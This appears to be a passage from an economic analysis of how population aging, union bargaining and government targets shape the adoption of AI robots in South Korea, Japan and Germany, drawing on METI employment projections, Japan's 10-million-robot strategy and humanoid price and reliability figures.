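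Jobs at Hyundai pay well enough that vacancies soon fill, so a robot there is unlikely to take a job that nobody wants. Robots are easier to accept where the work is painful and the worker keeps a job, as with the welders at Kawasaki Heavy Industries or a care worker with a bad back. The national average does not show this difference.

Labor shortages can even help workers resist automation. An employer that has trouble finding skilled staff loses more from a strike and cannot easily threaten to replace the strikers. Aging may therefore give some unions more power to delay or shape automation while giving employers more reason to want it.

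An older workforce also makes the retirement age part of the dispute. A Hyundai worker who is 55 in 2026 would leave in 2031 if the retirement age were 60, perhaps before Atlas has reached many South Korean production lines. If it were 65, the same person would work until 2036 and be much more likely to work alongside the robots or lose a job to them. The later retirement age would also double the pay lost if the worker were laid off immediately, from 370 million won to 740 million won, using the figures above and ignoring raises.

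A later retirement age makes it harder for the company to reduce staff without dismissals. If 1,000 workers retire in a typical year, immediately raising the retirement age from 60 to 65 would delay about 5,000 departures, an eighth of the union's membership. Management therefore has a reason to negotiate over retirement and robots together, even though extending working lives is the usual policy for easing a labor shortage.

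Replacing retired workers with robots is still a problem for a union, because it loses members even when nobody loses a job. This helps explain why the deal included new hires. But 500 hires over two years equal only about 1.3% of the membership, and they would replace a quarter of retiring workers if 1,000 retired each year. The jobs left unfilled would be lost to young people who would otherwise have applied, and who have no vote in the union. In Germany, such newcomers accounted for more than half of the factory jobs lost to robots.

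### Union agreements in Japan and Germany

Japanese carmakers and their unions faced a similar question when robots spread in the 1980s. In March 1983 Nissan and its union signed an agreement on new technology. Nissan promised to consult the union before introducing robots, not to dismiss or lay off members because of them, and to train workers whose jobs changed. The agreement gave the union a clearer promise about jobs than the reported terms at Hyundai do, but not the veto that Hyundai's union later asked for.

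Nissan could afford the promise because a growing car industry had other jobs for displaced workers. The promise also covered only job losses caused by technology. When Nissan was in financial trouble in 1999, it announced 21,000 job cuts and closed factories. A similar promise may cost Hyundai more today because it faces American tariffs and strong competition from Chinese carmakers.

In Germany, the law gives workers some of these rights without a strike. Employers must inform the works council in good time about plans for new technical systems and discuss the effects on employees. Since 2021 the law has explicitly included AI. Employers also need the council's consent to use technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides cannot agree. This rule would probably cover a humanoid robot with cameras. The council could then negotiate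 over how the company uses the recordings, but it could not forbid the robot simply because it replaces someone. When a company makes large job cuts, the council can usually obtain compensation for the people affected.

South Korea is still working out its own rules. *AI era forces Korea's labor, capital to negotiate new 'survival pact'* (Jung, 2026) reports that experts there want new arrangements for retraining, a stronger safety net and ethical standards for AI at work. Retraining would help some people who need work fill vacant jobs, but a Hyundai worker who retrained for elder care would still take a large pay cut. A safety net that replaced some of the lost pay for several years would more directly address the reason such workers oppose robots.

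## Forecasts of where and how fast automation will be deployed

Japan's industry ministry projects that in 2040 the country will have a shortage of about 2 million production workers and a surplus of more than 4 million office workers. Both figures depend heavily on the ministry's assumptions about AI and about which jobs people will take, so the projection does not directly forecast where employers will buy robots.

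### How the ministry gets its numbers

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI, 経済産業省) published its first projections of the country's 2040 employment structure in June 2025 and revised them in March 2026. The figures below come from METI's *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (June 2026).

| Millions of workers | Employed in 2022 | Supply in 2040 | Demand in 2040 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
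| Office workers | 14.55 | 14.76 | 10.39 | +4.37 |
| Production workers | 8.35 | 5.25 | 7.31 | −2.06 |
| Other front-line workers, such as builders and service staff | 28.03 | 24.98 | 25.52 | −0.54 |
| Professionals | 12.88 | 16.86 | 18.67 | −1.81 |
| Professionals who put AI and robots to use | 2.36 | 4.43 | 7.82 | −3.39 |

METI starts with a model of the whole economy, which 深尾 (2025), in *AI・ロボット技術の進展と2040年産業構造の推計*, describes. The model gives the number of workers each industry will need. METI divides them among occupations by extending past trends, then subtracts the work that machines could do:

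*demand for an occupation = workers needed without AI × (1 − share of their hours that AI and robots take over)*

METI estimates labor supply by multiplying the projected population by expected employment rates, then divides the total among occupations by again extending past trends. It subtracts demand from supply to get the gap. This subtraction does not account for wages rising in short-staffed occupations or people avoiding crowded ones.

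The surplus of office workers depends almost entirely on the share of their hours that AI takes over. METI estimates that without generative AI, demand for office workers would be 15.3 million, about half a million more than the supply. In its main estimate, AI takes over 32% of their hours, leaving a surplus of 4.37 million. If AI advances faster, demand would fall to 6.8 million and the surplus would be about 8 million. The 2025 version projected a surplus of only 2.14 million. For the newer version, METI used the same national population projection but re-examined the effects of AI and robots on each occupation.

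The shortage of production workers has a different cause, which is that METI projects a continuation of the long movement of workers out of factory jobs. From 2022 to 2040, demand for production workers falls by 12% and supply by 37%, while the total workforce shrinks by only 6%, from 67.1 million to 63.0 million. If the number of production workers fell only as fast as the workforce, there would be 7.85 million of them in 2040, a surplus of about half a million. Aging contributes to this trend because many factory workers are retiring, but so do young people's choices about education and work, which higher factory pay could change.

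In the projection, Tokyo and its three neighboring prefectures have a surplus of 1.93 million workers, mostly in offices, while the rest of the Kanto region is short by 890,000 and Tohoku, in the northeast, by 530,000. Employers in the two areas with shortages would have the most trouble hiring for manual work. They may also have trouble finding engineers to install machines, because almost every region is short of professionals.

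### Two forecasts 11 million workers apart

Both forecasts are for the same aging country and the same year, but METI expects no large labor shortage overall, whereas Recruit Works Institute expects a shortage of 11 million workers. METI's supply forecast is 5.3 million higher than the institute's 57.7 million because METI expects more people to work. Its demand forecast is about 5.7 million lower than the institute's 68.7 million. The disagreement is therefore split roughly equally between labor supply and labor demand.

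METI's low forecast of demand depends on the ambitious assumption that private domestic investment will grow by 4% a year in nominal terms and reach 200 trillion yen in fiscal 2040, a target that government and business leaders have set. In this scenario, the economy grows by 1.7% a year in real terms, better equipment lets each worker produce more, and AI, robots and retraining together reduce the number of workers needed by about 2 million. METI's *Fourth Report of the Committee on New Direction* (2025) also has a base case without the new industrial policies, in which investment grows by 0.7% a year and the economy by 0.1%. METI warns that essential services could not keep up with demand in that case.

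The forecasters also have different aims. Recruit Works Institute warns in *未来予測2040 労働供給制約社会がやってくる*, the Japanese original of its simulation, that Japan may be unable to supply the labor that daily life requires. METI wants companies to invest, and hopes a credible, bright outlook will overcome pessimism about population decline. In its slides on the 2025 report, METI states that the purpose is not to "predict and guess" the future. Nomura Research Institute has made its own estimate, and 松岡 and 早川 (2026), in *人的資本経営に求められる労働需給将来推計*, also put the 2040 shortage at about 11 million. This gives Recruit Works' estimate some support, though the two could agree because they share assumptions.

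### Why a shortage is not a forecast of adoption

METI had already subtracted the work it expects machines to do when it arrived at a shortage of 2.06 million production workers. Treating that shortage as future robot sales would count some of the same automation twice and assume that machines can also do the remaining work.

METI projects that demand for the engineers and others needed to put AI and robots to use will more than triple, from 2.36 million to 7.82 million, while supply will reach only 4.43 million. If employers cannot find these people, they will automate less than METI assumes, and labor shortages elsewhere will be larger. Part of the labor shortage METI projects is therefore a reason to expect slower adoption.

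A labor shortage can also leave work undone. METI calculates that demand for elder care in Japan would amount to 11 trillion yen of value added in 2040, but in its base case the sector would provide only 9 trillion, leaving about a fifth of demand unmet. In the more optimistic case, the sector would provide 17 trillion yen. Output per hour would be 25% higher than in the base case and total hours worked 47% higher, so even this outcome depends more on finding staff than on machines.

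### The plan for 10 million robots

The Japanese government's AI robotics strategy, *AIロボティクス戦略* (2026), sets a target of about 10 million AI robots in Japan by 2040. An earlier overview, from March, did not include this number. The government added it on May 27, together with a commitment to sector-by-sector targets.

The strategy focuses on multipurpose robots, meaning machines that can move on legs or wheels, perceive their surroundings and do various tasks. It excludes self-driving cars and drones. It covers 18 sectors, including small-batch manufacturing, logistics, construction, retail, hotels, farming, elder care, policing and defense.

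The government's sector roadmaps set targets of 160,000 robots in small-batch manufacturing by 2030 and 2.21 million by 2040. The logistics targets for those years are 80,000 and 1.6 million. The two sectors' 2040 targets make up 38% of the 10 million. According to a note, the targets assume that all necessary policy resources are available.

If large-scale buying starts in 2027, Japan would have to buy an average of about 714,000 robots a year to reach 10 million by 2040. Japan installed about 36,000 industrial robots in 2025, and the world installed about 600,000. Under the plan, Japan would buy more multipurpose robots a year than the world now buys industrial ones, although the comparison is imperfect because conventional factory arms are a different product.

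Most of the growth would have to come after 2030. The number of robots in manufacturing and logistics would increase sixteenfold between 2030 and 2040, or about 32% a year. If the other sectors followed the same path, Japan would have around 630,000 robots in 2030 and would then add about 940,000 a year. If all 10 million must operate at once, it would also have to replace those that wear out.

The announced money is small for that many robots. Planned public and private investment in physical AI totals 10.5 trillion yen by 2040, according to a secondhand report, Digital Today's *Japan to invest 100 trillion won in physical AI through 2040*. Even if companies spent all of it on robots, it would come to about 1 million yen per robot, a fifth of the price of the Zeals D1 humanoid. Much of it will go elsewhere, including up to $6.1 billion in reported government funding for a Japanese AI model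 from Noetra, a consortium that includes SoftBank and Sony (The Star's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026)). In the summary of its main measures, the government promises help for robot makers, support for buyers and steady public orders for uses such as disaster response and defense, but gives no budget.

The robot plan also matches the employment projection poorly. If 10 million robots did all the work that METI expects AI, robots and retraining to save, each would replace only a fifth of a worker. Either each robot would do very little, or Japan would need far fewer of them, or the projection greatly underestimates automation. METI published the revised projection before the government added the 10 million target, so perhaps nobody has reconciled the two.

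### What happened to earlier targets

Japan's 2015 New Robot Strategy aimed to expand the market for robots outside manufacturing twentyfold, to 1.2 trillion yen, by 2020. A METI briefing from January 2026 puts the world market for service robots at 2.8 trillion yen in 2022 and Japanese companies' share at 11.7%, or about 330 billion yen. That is little more than a quarter of the goal, two years after the deadline, though the figures are not fully comparable because the briefing counts companies' worldwide sales and includes drones. Japanese companies had a much larger share of the industrial robot market, at 65.9%.

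According to the government's own review in the 2026 strategy, earlier programs produced trials and some pioneering users, but robots did not spread as widely as expected. Too few integrators could handle work that was hard to automate, and demand never became large and steady enough for robot makers to invest in mass production. Prices therefore stayed high, which kept demand low. The new strategy tries to break this cycle by supporting buyers and makers together, which addresses a real cause of the earlier failure. However, a member of the government's expert panel pointed out that AI alone will not bring robots into workplaces, because companies also have to reorganize the work.

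In December 2023, South Korea's government announced a plan to deploy more than 1 million robots across all industries by 2030, with an investment of 3 trillion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Distribution of 1 Million Robots by 2030*. If the million are all new, that is about 143,000 a year, compared with roughly 31,000 industrial robots a year now. Service robots, such as those that carry dishes in restaurants, would have to make up most of the difference.

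Forecasts of care-worker shortages have a mixed record. In 2015 Japan's health ministry forecast a shortage of about 380,000 care workers in 2025, with 2.53 million needed and 2.15 million available. The supply forecast was close, since Japan had about 2.13 million care workers in fiscal 2023. The demand forecast is much harder to check, because job vacancy statistics don't capture the need for care workers when a family looks after a parent because no care home has a place.

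Japan is currently projected to need 2.72 million care workers by 2040, 570,000 more than the 2.15 million who worked in care in 2022. The projected shortage of 570,000 therefore assumes that the care workforce stays the same size. If it shrank by 6%, as METI projects for the total workforce, the shortage would be about 700,000. Neither the old forecast nor the new one includes the number of care robots that homes will buy.

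### How many robots would aging add?

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate 1.6 more robots per 1,000 workers for each 10-point rise in the aging ratio, which can be used to project the effect of aging separately. Everyone who will be 21 or older in 2040 has already been born, so past births give a reasonable idea of how much the ratio will rise. By a rough count that allows for deaths and some immigration, it would rise from 71% to 121% in South Korea between 2025 and 2040, and from 97% to 124% in Japan.

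| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the aging ratio, 2025 to 2040 | 50 points | 27 points |
| Additional robots per 1,000 workers | 8 | 4.3 |
| Range implied by the margin of error | 3 to 12 | 1.6 to 6.5 |
| Robots per 1,000 manufacturing employees in 2025 | 107 | 45 |

By this estimate, 15 years of aging would raise robot density by about 7% in South Korea and 10% in Japan. These figures may be somewhat high because the original estimate covers 21 years of robot purchases. Japan has roughly 10 million manufacturing employees, so an increase of 4.3 robots per 1,000 employees would be about 43,000 robots, only slightly more than the country installed in 2025. The government's target for small-batch manufacturing is about 50 times as large. In the EU, density rose by about 6 robots per 1,000 employees in the five years to 2025, far too quickly for aging to be the main reason.

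This calculation could be badly wrong for physical AI. The estimate is based on factory robots bought between 1993 and 2014, in a sample without Japan. It doesn't cover warehouses, building sites or hospitals, where few robots were used at the time.

Aging could have a larger effect on adoption of the new machines. If a robot costs slightly more than a worker in many occupations, a small rise in wages will make it worth buying in all of them. But the effect could also be smaller. If robots, like some office AI, become much cheaper than workers everywhere, aging will hardly affect adoption. A single estimate based on welding robots cannot account for both possibilities.

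### Prices and capability

For an employer choosing between a robot and a worker, halving the robot's price has the same effect as doubling the worker's wage. Aging is unlikely to double wages. Even in METI's optimistic case, real wages rise by 1.3% a year, or 28% from 2021 to 2040, and that includes growth from causes other than aging. A 22% fall in robot prices would encourage automation as much as that 28% rise in wages.

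A July 2026 table from the Japanese telecommunications association TELESA (2026) lists the Unitree G1 humanoid at $13,400 and UBTECH's Walker S2 at $112,000. The G1 is mainly for research and the Walker S2 is for factories and logistics, so the gap does not show that the same machine has become cheaper. But if the price of factory humanoids fell close to that of research models, it would affect adoption far more than any change in wages that aging is likely to cause.

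Humanoid output is still small. The two Chinese companies together made about 6,600 humanoids in 2025 and aimed for 20,000 to 30,000 in 2026, according to TELESA. Japan's plan would require more than 100 times their 2025 output every year, although the plan also includes wheeled and four-legged robots.

A low price doesn't make a robot useful if it keeps making mistakes, but capability is improving quickly. Google DeepMind's "Gemini Robotics 2.5" (November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is impressive for a general-purpose machine, but not yet enough for unattended work. If that rate applied to each part and the robot handled one part a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. If an employee needed two minutes to fix each failure, that would take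 about 38 minutes per shift. At 99.5% success, there would be two or three failures requiring about five minutes of help, so one person could look after many more robots.

How reliable a robot must be depends on the job. Dropping a car part does little harm, but nobody would accept a robot that drops one nursing home resident in 25. This is a good reason to expect the same technology to reach factories years before it is used for hands-on care, even if nursing homes have worse staff shortages.

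### Forecasts that include both population and AI

Hoshino Takuya of the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute combines population decline with AI in *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか* (2026). Hoshino scores how much of each Japanese occupation software and physical AI could replace, then applies the scores to a projection of labor supply and demand:

| Scenario for 2050 | Overall result |
|---|---|
| AI does not spread | Shortage of 15.7 million workers |
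| AI software spreads | Surplus of 8.2 million in some occupations, shortage of 5.5 million in others |
| AI software and physical AI both spread | Surplus of 13.4 million |

Adding both software and physical AI to a scenario with no AI changes the projected labor balance by 29 million workers, nearly twice the shortage that population decline alone creates. With software AI alone, there is a surplus of office workers, but care, medicine, construction, cooking, driving and cleaning remain short of workers. Adding physical AI turns the shortages in farming, carrying and some factory work into surpluses. A country can therefore have millions more clerical workers than it needs and still have too few people to build houses. METI expects the same pattern on a smaller scale.

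Both forecasts treat technology as an input. METI sets the effect of AI on productivity outside its economic model, and Hoshino compares scenarios in which AI does or doesn't spread. A worse labor shortage doesn't make employers adopt faster in either forecast. The forecasts can therefore show what automation would do to an aging labor market, but not whether aging speeds up automation.

A forecast of adoption would also need to account for the price of each machine, how long employers take to recover the cost, how many integrators are available and what safety rules allow. For care, it would need the fees that care homes receive, and for car plants, how much unions can delay robots. Many of these factors change from year to year, which helps explain why forecasters prefer to estimate labor shortages.

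### What to expect first

Manufacturing and logistics should get AI robots first because their work is repetitive, mistakes do little harm, and large companies have engineers and money. The government's strategy overview gives a similar order based on technical difficulty. Before 2030, it prioritizes inspection, carrying, cleaning, loading, handling objects, and welding, painting or machining. It leaves work that needs finger dexterity until about 2030 or later. In care, the early tasks on the roadmap are keeping records, tidying rooms and serving meals, which need extra safety development because frail people are nearby.

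South Korea, Japan and Germany have the strongest combination of aging, high wages and industries that already use robots. China should install the most robots in total because it has the largest manufacturing workforce and makes many of the machines. A young country can adopt robots early if a foreign company builds a new plant there, as Hyundai's plan for the US state of Georgia illustrates, so where robots are deployed first is a poor test of the link with aging. Comparing robots per worker in the same industry across countries would be a better test.

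| Expectation | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|
| Factories and warehouses adopt AI robots before care homes | By 2030, Japanese care homes have more multipurpose robots per worker than warehouses do |
| Older countries use more AI robots than younger ones with similar wages | In 2030, American car plants have as many AI robots per worker as German, Japanese and South Korean ones |
| Care robots carry and clean well before they wash or lift people unaided | Homes widely use robots that wash or lift residents without a helper by 2030 |
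| Aging does little to speed up office AI | Among countries with similar incomes and industries, the older ones consistently adopt it faster |
| Japan falls far short of 10 million AI robots by 2040 | Manufacturing and logistics reach their combined target of 240,000 in 2030, and the number keeps growing by 30% a year |

The 2030 targets are the most useful early check on Japan's plan, provided the government counts robots the same way throughout. If it added robot vacuum cleaners or conventional factory arms to the total, the targets would be much easier to reach, but the total wouldn't show whether multipurpose robots had spread. A count of robots in regular use, with the hours each works, would be harder to inflate than a count of robots delivered.
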